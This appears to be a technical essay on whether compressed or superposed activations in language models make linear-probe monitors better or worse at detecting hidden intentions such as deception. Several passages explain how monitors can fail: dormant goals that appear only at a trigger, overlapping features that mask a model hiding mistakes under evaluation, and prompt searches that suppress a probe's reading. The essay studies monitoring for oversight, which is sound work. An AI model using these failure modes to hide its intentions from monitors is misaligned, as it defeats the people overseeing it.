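The theorem does not apply when a model conceals its goal, which is when a monitor would be most useful. Nobody can recognize the goal from the continuations such a model writes, so the goal is not redundant. Even when the theorem applies, the activations may determine the intention in a way too complicated for a linear probe to read. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem does not show that an AI's goals are among the small summaries that large systems often have.

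### When would compression keep an intention?

Information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, offers a different reason to expect intentions to stand out. It describes an ideal representation Z of an input X for predicting an output Y as the one that minimizes

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The first term penalizes storing information about the input, the second rewards information that helps prediction, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A representation that followed this rule would discard the wording of a request but keep whatever affects the answer. If an intention affects the answer, a monitor would have less irrelevant information to search through to find it.

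Whether the rule keeps an intention depends on how often the intention affects the output. Suppose the prompt gives a model one of two equally likely goals, and the goal shows in the output in one conversation out of 10,000. Storing the goal every time takes 1 bit and improves prediction by an average of 0.0001 bits, which is worthwhile only if β is above 10,000. If the model can recognize those rare conversations from the prompt, it can store the goal only there. It then stores an average of 0.0001 bits per conversation, which equals the improvement in prediction, so any β above 1 is enough. Under strong compression, a dormant intention would therefore be absent until its trigger appeared, and a monitor that checked only ordinary conversations would miss it.

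The rule also merges motives that lead to the same output. If one model answers honestly because it values honesty and another does so to earn trust that it will later abuse, the difference does not help predict today's answer. The rule also does not require a goal that a model has in every conversation to show up as a difference between activations, because such a goal does not vary with the input and so contributes zero bits to I(X; Z).

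Ordinary training may not follow the rule. Oomerjee and colleagues prove that the standard objective, predicting each next token, is a lower bound on a quantity that increases with how much the stored keys and values retain about the input and how well they predict what comes next. They conclude that training pushes models to compress their inputs as little as possible. The bound alone does not prove this, because the quantity is a sum, which can rise while one of its terms falls. But the result of Nikolaou and colleagues also supports the conclusion. If activations determine the input exactly, I(X; Z) is as high as it can be, so a low effective rank in the middle layers is not a sign that the model has discarded irrelevant information.

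### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

Even if nothing is lost, the number of dimensions affects how easily a probe can separate intentions. Take p points in N dimensions, placed so that no N of them are linearly dependent, and label each one "honest" or "deceptive" at random. A linear probe with its threshold at zero can reproduce

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

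of the 2ᵖ possible labellings. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. If the boundary between the two classes can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so one old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

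C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

The fraction of labellings a probe can separate falls sharply around p = 2N, where p is the number of points and N is the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions, a probe can separate every labelling of 10 points and half of all labellings of 20 points, but only about one in 1,900 labellings of 40 points. With 4,096 dimensions, it can separate half of all labellings of 8,192 points.

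This looks like an argument against compression, since more dimensions let a probe draw more distinctions. But the labels in the theorem are random, so a probe with many dimensions can also fit labels that mean nothing. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many labelled points it takes before a new point has only one possible classification. As long as two boundaries fit the training data and disagree about the new point, its classification is ambiguous. If every separable labelling is equally likely and there are γ training points per dimension, the share of new points that remain ambiguous approaches

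1/(γ − 1) for γ above 2,

and is close to 100% below that. To bring it down to 10%, a developer needs 11 labelled examples per dimension, or about 45,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions and about 110 in ten. This is the clearest theoretical benefit of a bottleneck for oversight, because labelled examples of hidden goals are scarce. It depends on the relevant direction being among the ten that remain.

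Cover's calculation ignores the tendency of real data to bunch by category, and a probe trained on well-separated groups needs far fewer examples.

### Compression within categories and across them

The effect of bunching is the subject of Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. They replace each point with a manifold, a whole set of activations that belong to one category. A category might be "promises to keep a secret", with one activation for each way of phrasing the promise. The capacity α is the largest number of randomly labelled categories per dimension that a linear probe can still separate. For categories that each extend in D dimensions,

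2/(1 + 2D) ≤ α ≤ 2.

The upper limit is Cover's result for categories that are single points. The lower limit applies to categories that extend without end. To keep such a category on one side of the boundary, the probe has to ignore all D directions in which it varies. P categories therefore use up PD dimensions and leave N − PD for telling them apart. Cover's theorem then gives a capacity of P = 2(N − PD), which rearranges to the lower limit. In 4,096 dimensions, categories that each vary in ten directions have a guaranteed capacity of about 390, compared with 8,192 for points.

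Real categories have a finite size, and their capacity lies between these limits. They behave almost like points if their radius, relative to the distance of their centre from the origin, is well below roughly 1/√D. Capacity is also higher when labels are rare. If only a small fraction f of the categories is labelled "deceptive", the capacity for points grows in proportion to 1/(f |log f|). Large categories lose this advantage once f times the squared radius is well above 1, when the capacity falls to about 1/D however rare the label is.

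A bottleneck can make intentions easier or harder to read, depending on which dimensions it removes. Suppose honest and deceptive answers are centred at −1 and +1 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero misclassifies 16% of them. If compression halves each group's standard deviation without moving the centres, the error falls to 2.3%. If it removes the direction, the error rises to 50%.

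A layer and the categories it represents can shrink at the same time. If the layer shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 1,024 while each category shrinks from ten dimensions to two, the guaranteed capacity rises only from about 390 to 410. Effective rank would drop whether the categories became compact or merged, so a developer cannot use it to tell which happened.

Chun and colleagues measured this kind of capacity in their reasoning experiment. For each step, they computed the smallest number of dimensions in which "true" and "false" would still be separable after a random projection. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the step's answer, then fell almost to chance level. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step depended on the answer. The pattern also appeared when the model judged applicants' eligibility from a short prose description, and persisted when the prompt stopped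 the model from writing out the earlier results. However, trained linear probes could still recover an answer with more than 90% accuracy during the next two steps.

Chun and colleagues interpret this as the difference between information the model retains and information ready for use. They suggest that models free up room in the residual stream by moving old results out of the way, which keeps the dimension low. Two measures of dimension stayed at around ten throughout, though all 256 problems shared one format, which would itself limit how much the activations vary. But the dimension barely changed while capacity rose and fell, so low dimension cannot explain why the answers were easy to separate at one moment and hard at the next. A monitor might gain more from reading activations just before the model acts than from choosing the layer with the lowest rank.

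## Why might compression make features harder to tell apart?

Compression might make features harder to tell apart because of superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Each overlap adds error to a monitor's reading. The size of the error depends on how many features are active at once and how many dimensions they share, and a bottleneck can change either number.

### Signal and interference

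Suppose a layer has d dimensions and represents m features, and each feature i has a direction aᵢ of length 1. If zᵢ is the strength of feature i on a given token, the activation is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Most strengths are zero on any one token. Let k be the number that are not. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of the activation with aᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products:

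aᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from the other active features. Each of them contributes its strength times its overlap with feature i. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. It can also be negative, so contributions may partly cancel.

When m is larger than d, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, says that at least one pair of features must overlap, in one sense or the other, by

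√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), derives a lower bound on the largest overlap between m features in d dimensions. The derivation uses a table of all the overlaps, with one row and one column per feature. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions) add up to m. At most d eigenvalues differ from zero, because the features lie in d dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least m²/d, the total when d of them are equal and the rest are zero. The squares of all the table's entries have the same sum. Subtracting the diagonal, which contributes m, leaves at least m(m − d)/d spread over the m(m − 1) overlaps between different features. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so it is at least (m −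 d)/(d(m − 1)).

For a million features, the bound is 0.0156 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.044 in 512. Both are very close to 1/√d, the typical overlap between two random directions, so arranging the features carefully barely reduces their overlap on average. In 4,096 dimensions, the best possible arrangement of a million features has a mean squared overlap only 0.4% lower than a random one.

### What sparsity changes

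Elhage and colleagues developed the idea with a very small network. It multiplies a list of artificial feature strengths, z, by a matrix W to get a shorter list, then reconstructs z as ReLU(WᵀWz + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. Each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on more important features.

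When all five features were always active, the trained two-dimensional network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarer, it represented more of them, in directions that overlapped. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

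The survey by Shi and colleagues describes the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. The network stores them in opposite directions, so the activation is z₁ − z₂. A positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second, and the ReLU sets the absent feature's negative reading to zero. The only error occurs when both features are active and cancel out. If each feature is independently active with strength 1 and probability p, storing both gives an expected squared error of 2p², while dropping one gives p. Storing both is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1% its error is fifty times smaller.

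The network gives up the case where both features are active, and no method of reading the activation can recover it. If the two features were "under evaluation" and "hiding a mistake", a model hiding a mistake under evaluation would have the same activation as a model that was neither under evaluation nor hiding a mistake.

A feature can also disappear altogether. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime of partial representation, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. Which features survive depends on how important they are to the training objective. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition affected the less important features first. A feature that matters a great deal to an overseer but rarely improves the model's predictions could therefore be among the first to share its direction with other features.

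### How the error grows

In a large layer of width d where features have random directions, the interference from k active features of strength 1 behaves like a sum of k random steps, each about 1/√d long. Its standard deviation is therefore about √(k/d). *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same figure. A monitor might flag a feature when its reading exceeds 0.5, halfway between absent (0) and present (1).

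| Active features k | Dimensions d | Noise √(k/d) | Error rate at a threshold of 0.5 | Share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.07% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 512 | 0.44 | 13% | 47% |
| 12 | 512 | 0.15 | 0.05% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the layer to an eighth of its width raises the error rate nearly 200-fold, and moving the threshold does not fix this. But if the bottleneck also removes enough irrelevant features to cut the number of active ones to about an eighth, the error rate returns to its original level. The error rate depends on the ratio of active features to dimensions, so a bottleneck that keeps the same features active in fewer dimensions can make a monitor useless.

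Rescaling the activations does not make features easier to tell apart. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that rescaling multiplies signal and interference by the same factor.

### Where a fitted probe does better

A probe can use a different direction from that of the feature it reads. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A "cat" probe at right angles to the "happy" direction still reads "cat" without error. The probe's error depends on how much the probe overlaps with the other features' directions, and training can adjust the probe to reduce that overlap.

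A probe with d weights can be at right angles to at most d − 1 independent directions, so in 4,096 dimensions it cannot avoid interference from all of a million features. A fitted probe does no better than the simple readout if the interference is equally strong in every direction, but it gains more as the interference becomes less even. For example, if ten features that are often active cause half of the interference's variance, the probe can give up ten dimensions to remove that half. The error rate then falls from 0.07% to about 0.0003% in 4,096 dimensions, and from 13% to 5.5% in 512.

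The same paper describes an extreme case in which every feature's direction is the sum of a distinct part and a part shared by all features. Suppose the shared part is large enough that any two directions overlap by 0.99. If the features switch on independently, one direction carries about 99% of the variance, and the effective rank of a 4,096-dimensional layer is about 1.15. Yet a probe at right angles to the shared part reads each feature as well as it would if there were no shared part. This kind of spectral bottleneck doesn't harm a fitted probe, because the d in √(k/d) is the number of available dimensions, not the effective rank.

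Scoring probes by the variance they explain would understate how well they work. The survey by Shi and colleagues shows that, for m uncorrelated features with equal variance in d dimensions, even the best linear readout leaves an average of (m − d)/m of the variance unexplained. That is 99.6% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. In the same setting, a threshold gives the wrong answer only 0.07% of the time. Both figures can hold because a rare feature contributes little variance but can still stand out when it is active.

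### Typical inputs and worst cases

The table concerns a monitor that reads one feature. Vompa asks how wide a layer must be for all m readings to be accurate at once. If the directions are random and interference is the only source of error, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where ε is the largest error allowed in any reading and δ is the probability of failure. For fixed ε and δ, the required width grows in proportion to k log m. With a million features, 100 of them active, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could guarantee this for about 26 active features. With 100 active, a 0.07% error rate would produce some 690 false readings among the million features, alongside the 100 real ones.

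This guarantee covers typical inputs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* asks for more, namely a linear reader that stays within ε for every possible combination of k active features. The required width is then at most of the order of k² log m, and at least of the order of

(k² / log k) × log(m/k).

The upper limit comes from choosing feature directions at random. If no two features overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features cannot cause an error above ε. Random directions meet that condition once d is about (4k²/ε²) ln m.

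The lower limit on d is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of features and probes. A table of overlaps between probes and features has rank at most d, but it needs a high rank to have 1s on the diagonal and very small numbers everywhere else. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair whose overlap exceeds ε/k in absolute value. Counting these pairs shows that some probe must have such overlaps with at least 2k features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so switching on the corresponding k features shifts the probe's reading by more than ε. Adding an offset and a nonlinear function to the probe's output does not help much.

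The typical-case result assumes that the active features are chosen without regard to their directions. In a trained model, the directions are already fixed, and some combinations of features interfere much more than others. Suppose a probe reads one feature among a million, with random directions in 4,096 dimensions. One hundred other features chosen at random shift its reading up or down by about 0.16. The hundred with the largest positive overlaps raise it by about 6.2, six times the effect of the feature itself. Eight of them are enough to cross the threshold of 0.5.

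### Why rare combinations matter for safety

A random draw would practically never produce those hundred features, but safety-relevant inputs are not random. Someone who can try many prompts can search for combinations that raise or suppress a monitor's reading. Related features also tend to be active together, so a story about a spy may activate a dozen features close to deception. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is accurate in either case.

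An overseer may want to detect a combination of features, such as a question about a pathogen together with an intent to spread it. Li and colleagues analyse linear probes that add the readings of two features and check whether the total exceeds 1.5. With k active features in d dimensions, the noise in the total is about √(2k/d). For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, an input with only one of the two features causes a false alarm about 1.2% of the time, 17 times the error rate for a single feature. A monitor that applies a separate threshold to each feature and requires both to pass keeps the rate near 0.07%, which is a reason not to train one linear probe directly on the combination.

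A probe may also have been trained on too few combinations of features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial features. In its simplest setup, the training data contain feature 1 together with feature 2, and feature 2 together with feature 3, but never features 1 and 3 together. A probe for feature 1 can then score well in training by relying partly on feature 2. With up to 500 features in total, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the withheld combinations. A nonlinear method that was given the true feature directions, and searched for a small set of features that would reproduce each activation, was about 97% accurate.

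Such methods also need fewer dimensions, of the order of k log(m/k), and their guarantee covers every combination. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical width of 4,096 falls between the two. Both numbers are rough because they come from formulas with the unknown constants set to 1. In the paper's own simulations, nonlinear recovery began at about twice the formula's value, which would be roughly 1,840 dimensions here. The 20,000 figure also falls outside the conditions of its theorem, because with these values the proof of the lower limit applies only if the permitted error exceeds 2.2, more than twice the strength of a feature. The contrast between linear and quadratic growth still holds, but nobody has shown that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear probes in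 this case.

No one has shown that the failure on withheld combinations also occurs in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran only ordinary tests on language models, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. On eight text-classification datasets, linear probes on the activations of Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.6%, and their nonlinear method, with feature directions learned from data, averaged 95.8%.

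### Counting features layer by layer

Whether a real bottleneck raises or lowers the ratio of features to dimensions has to be measured. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) propose a way to count features using sparse autoencoders. They compute each learned feature's share of the total activation strength over many inputs, then apply the formula for effective rank to these shares. The result, called the number of effective features (F), estimates how many dimensions the layer would need to carry its features without interference. If F is larger than the layer's actual width, the compression is lossy. On toy models where the true amount of superposition was known, the count had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

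In Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 dimensions, the number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell through the middle ones, rose again and fell at the end. It peaked in an early feedforward block at either 5,600 or 10,000 (the paper gives both figures), which is about 11 or 20 per dimension.

Every layer of the model has the same width, so the dip in effective features in the middle layers suggests less superposition there, which should make those layers easier to read with a probe than the early peak. This evidence is inconclusive, because F measures how many features the model uses over a whole dataset, while interference on a given token depends on how many are active at once. Bereska and colleagues also call the finding exploratory and warn that absolute counts change with the size of the autoencoder.

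Bereska and colleagues also took transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and forced their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal model used about 12 effective features and the sorting model about 10. Below those widths, the models lost features rather than packing several into each dimension, and they eventually stopped working. The researchers suggest that these tasks need most of their features on every input, so sharing directions would cause constant interference. If a language model's plans draw on many features at once, a bottleneck might likewise remove parts of a plan instead of blurring them.

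### When interference helps

Interference can carry information as well as add noise when features tend to occur together, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, and the network stored them in overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" strengthened the reading of "Christmas".

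In the simplest case, without a ReLU, the feature strengths vary in no more than d ways and the network reconstructs them perfectly. The interference in reading feature i is then exactly

(1 − |wᵢ|²) zᵢ,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, which now may be shorter than 1. The feature itself supplies the share |wᵢ|² of the reading, and the features that occur with it supply the rest.

Tight bottlenecks make this arrangement more likely. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by topic. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. When it had six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs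 and used the ReLU to filter out the interference.

This interference may not help a monitor in unfamiliar cases, because, as Prieto and colleagues note, it no longer matches the signal when the correlations differ from those in training. Suppose the reading for deception gets 0.6 from the feature itself and 0.4 from companions such as secrecy and urgency. Ordinary deception then reads 1.0. Deception without the companions reads 0.6, and a hurried conversation about a surprise party, which has only the companions, reads 0.4. With noise of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.5, the monitor gets each of the last two wrong about 26% of the time, although its error rate on familiar cases is below 0.1%. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a reader has to recover without the usual companions, and a deceptive plan that looks like routine work poses the same problem.

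### Does an efficient code look random?

In coding theory, a file compressed as far as possible looks random to anyone without the decoder, because any visible pattern could have been used to make the file shorter. If training pushed the middle layers towards the most efficient code, their activity would look like noise to a monitor, while later layers that had learned to decode it could still use the information.

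The weak point is the assumption that training finds such a code. Vompa describes one that is denser than superposition, which lists the k active features by number, along with the strength of each. This list takes on the order of k numbers, while a sum of directions takes on the order of k log(m/k). But a small error in an entry can turn feature 5,012 into the unrelated feature 5,013. In a sum of directions, a small error in the activation causes only a small error in the reading. A code with such jumps is also very hard to learn by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments. Superposition uses more numbers but is more robust, and a probe can exploit that redundancy.

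Because features must serve many later circuits, they are also more likely to be stored in a format that a linear probe can read, though this is not guaranteed. Vompa notes that transformers can decode nonlinearly over several steps, so a model could in principle use features packed too densely for a single-step probe to read. How much language models do this is unknown.

Unlike a perfectly compressed file, activations that are sums of a few directions also contain statistical patterns that an outsider can detect. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers activations that combine at most K features from a fixed dictionary of directions. If the inputs produce a rich enough variety of combinations, any other dictionary that describes the activations perfectly, and is efficient in both its size and the number of features it uses, must need at least 2K features for some input. The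 original dictionary therefore stands out because it never needs more than K.

Finding that dictionary in practice is much harder. The dictionary-learning method of Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered 100 artificial features in 47 dimensions almost perfectly from 1,000 examples. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, even though a reader given the true directions still did well. At that scale, a superposed code looks partly random to someone who has to discover all of it without labels.

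A monitor needs only the directions relevant to its task, and its developer can use labelled examples to find them. If the developer averages the activations of n examples with a feature and n without it, the difference between the averages points along the feature's direction, with some random error. The squared length of that error is about 2k/n, where k is the number of other features active in each example. When k is 100, about 850 examples of each kind give an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe along that estimate has an error rate of about 0.2%. The total of about 1,700 labelled examples is far below the 45,000 that Cover's calculation gave for arbitrary labels. When k is 12, about 100 examples of each kind are enough.

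This estimate does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a narrower layer makes the direction harder to read but not harder to find. The calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in the labelled feature. If every deceptive example is also tense, the difference between the averages includes tension, and collecting more examples of the same kind will not remove it.

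## Do the most compressed layers give the best readings?

Theory alone does not settle whether compression helps a monitor, but researchers can test this on existing models by measuring how compressed each layer is, training the same kind of probe at every layer, and checking whether the most compressed layers give the best readings. Several groups have done this since 2023, with different results. Most of them probed for ordinary properties, such as a text's topic or whether an answer is correct, so their results concern reading in general, not the detection of bad intentions.

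### The advantage of the middle layers

The best-known result in favour of compression comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The benchmark measures how well a single vector represents a whole text, and the tasks include recognizing toxic conversations, grouping scientific papers and judging how similar two sentences are. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that process text from left to right; BERT, a transformer that processes the whole text at once; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

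Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger left-to-right models. Scores peaked between 25% and 75% of model depth, where they were 10–20% higher than in early and late layers. But next-token predictions decoded from each layer kept improving up to the last layer. The late layers apparently turn a general description of the text into a specific prediction, which is less useful to a probe.

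Both groups link the middle layers' advantage to compression. Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy, the entropy of each prompt's activations. In Pythia-410M, layers with lower prompt entropy tended to score higher, and they suggest that these layers have discarded noise and kept the information needed for the tasks. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama 3 8B's intermediate layers and performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

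Other results from the same experiments weaken this link. BERT and Mamba also do better in their intermediate layers, but BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat, so intermediate layers can do better without a deep dip in entropy. Skean and colleagues also examined two versions of Llama 3 8B given extra training to produce better text vectors. Both became less sensitive to typos and split words, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other.

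Entropy was also not the best predictor of scores in Pythia-410M. Two of the three strongest predictors, DiME and InfoNCE, measure whether two corrupted copies of a text get vectors that are more similar to each other than to those of other texts, which is close to what a classifier needs. Prompt entropy measures how much token activations vary *within* a text. If all the tokens in each text shared one activation, and that activation differed from text to text, prompt entropy would be zero but a probe could still tell the texts apart. If every text instead contained the same varied set of activations, entropy would be high but the texts would be indistinguishable.

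The depth at which scores peak is also weak evidence. The entropy valley, which comes mostly from the first token's massive activation, spans about 65% of a model's depth, so a peak at a random depth would usually fall inside it.

### Weak meaning at the lowest entropy

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the most compressed layers represent meaning best. They gave models sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that reuses the original's words but changes its meaning. The original might be "the assistant hid the error from the user", the paraphrase "the user never learned of the mistake, which the assistant concealed", and the distractor "the user hid the error from the assistant". A layer passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each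 other than either is to the distractor. A monitor that fails such a test is responding to vocabulary instead of to what happened.

With vectors averaged over all tokens, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the current token from its activation, and these did worst at about the same depth. MTEB scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped there too, although reranking stayed flat and clustering generally improved with depth. These weak results came 40–60% of the way through the layers, where entropy reached its lowest point and began to rise. Activations separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers.

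This conflicts with the result of Skean and colleagues, who also ran MTEB tasks layer by layer. The two studies used different models, and two of those in the newer study, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, were trained specifically to produce text vectors, so a late peak in them is unsurprising. A late peak is harder to explain in the other models tested, the ordinary versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

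Averaging may account for part of the dip. Suppose the average includes a first token of norm 1,000 that is the same in every text. After scaling to length 1, all the averaged vectors point in almost the same direction, and the distance between two texts depends on the difference between the *sums* of their ordinary activations. A paraphrase of a different length then looks far away, while a distractor that reuses the original's words looks close. Last-token vectors avoid this problem, and their pass rate mostly stagnated in the middle layers instead of dipping. But KaLM, which can attend to the whole text at once, had a similar weak region although its entropy hardly changed with depth, so neither the first token's large norm nor low entropy can be the whole explanation.

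Evo, a model trained on DNA, gives another example of good readings outside the compressed layers. In *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), layer 10 of Evo was the best for predicting antibiotic resistance. Effective rank peaked at layers 9 and 10 and collapsed at layer 11, where the first token's activation norm became very large.

The choice of measurement can even reverse which layers count as compressed. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) tested how accurately a limited number of directions could reproduce the activations in feedforward blocks. The middle layers needed more directions than the others, with nearly the same pattern across five English datasets and a Chinese one. By this measure, finding the best readings in the middle layers would support a link between better readings and higher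 dimension.

### Why orientation matters more than size

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how probe performance relates to dimension. They used 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave each model a question with a correct or an incorrect answer and trained linear probes on the last token's activation to tell whether the answer was correct. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. At the best layers, AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

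Intrinsic dimension fell from 20–55 in the early layers to 8–12 at the best layers. The best layers were 46–75% of the way through the larger models and at the end of the three GPT-2 models. Lower dimension was associated with higher AUC (correlation −0.43), but dimension accounted for only 18% of the variance in AUC. Cho and colleagues conclude that the orientation of the subspace matters more than its size, and that a probe works better with ten dimensions aligned with the difference between correct and incorrect answers than with five that are not.

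A formula shows why. Suppose the two groups of answers form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, and let δ be the vector from one group's average to the other's. The best linear probe then has

AUC = Φ(s/√2), where s² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity s is the distance between the averages, measured in units of the spread along the way. Effective rank depends only on how large the variances are, while s also depends on which of the directions δ follows.

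For example, in a two-dimensional layer, each group might have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along the other, with the group averages 2 units apart. If the averages differ along the narrow direction, s is 2 and AUC is 0.92. If they differ along the wide one, s is 0.2 and AUC is 0.56, barely better than chance. The effective rank of the two groups together is about 1.10 in the first case and 1.06 in the second, so the probe does worse on the slightly more compressed layer.

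The experiments fit this account. Cho and colleagues used the labels to pick the directions that varied most closely with correctness, and in all 11 models these worked better than directions chosen without labels. In one model, the choice of layer mattered far more than the number of directions. A single direction chosen this way at layer 23 gave an AUC of 0.86 and five gave 0.92, while five chosen at the first layer gave only 0.52.

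In every model, AUC peaked with two to eight such directions and then declined. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. A probe on GPT-2's full activations scored 0.80, so the later directions probably fitted chance patterns in the training labels. The decline therefore does not show that a narrower layer would help.

Orientation can also change between datasets within the same model. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, so they tended to rank incorrect answers higher. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The two probe directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. For the larger, instruction-tuned models, training probes on several datasets at once raised the average AUC on three other question sets to between 0.73 and 0.91. A developer could not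 predict these results from knowing only that a layer had ten dimensions.

Further support comes from Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, who looked for ways to predict a model's MTEB scores without labels. For each model and task, they found how many directions, r, were needed to explain 95% of the variance at the last layer. They then compared the r strongest directions at the input with the r strongest at the output. If θ₁ to θᵣ are the angles between these two subspaces, the distance between them is

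√(θ₁² + … + θᵣ²).

Among 25 models built to produce text vectors, those with larger distances tended to score higher, and distance was the strongest of the three predictors tested. But distance depends on dimension as well as orientation. Because no angle can exceed 90 degrees, the largest possible distance grows with √r, so a model with a higher-dimensional last layer can reach a larger distance.

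### A low in one study, a peak in another

Two older studies, both co-written by Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio, reached apparently opposite conclusions about intrinsic dimension. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani et al., 2023) found that abstract content was clearest where dimension was lowest. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng et al., 2024) found that it emerged where dimension was highest.

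| | Valeriani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Protein and image transformers | Five language models with about 7 billion parameters |
| Vector for each input | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| Dimension estimate | From each point's two nearest neighbours | From more distant neighbours as well |
| Reading method | Share of nearest neighbours with the same label | Trained classifiers |
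| Result | Best at the low after an early peak | Reaches a high level during the peak and mostly stays there |

In the protein models, dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers and then fell to between 5 and 7. In that low region, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours were distant relatives with a similar structure, compared with about 40% at the last hidden layer. In the largest image model, the share of neighbours with the same label peaked at 35%, close to where dimension reached a local low of 22. The smallest image model had no such low because its dimension peaked only once, but this share still peaked at about the same depth. This suggests that depth mattered at least as much as dimension.

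Cheng and colleagues measured dimension on 20-word passages and found a peak that mostly fell between layers 7 and 20 of 32. During the peak, probes became poor at recovering sentence length and good at detecting scrambled word order and incoherent sentences. Linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also reached their full accuracy in these layers. The peak vanished when the researchers shuffled the words, which suggests the extra dimensions come from processing the structure of language.

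The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the language models, accuracy stayed high even as dimension fell after its peak. The peak therefore marks where abstract content first becomes readable rather than where it is most readable.

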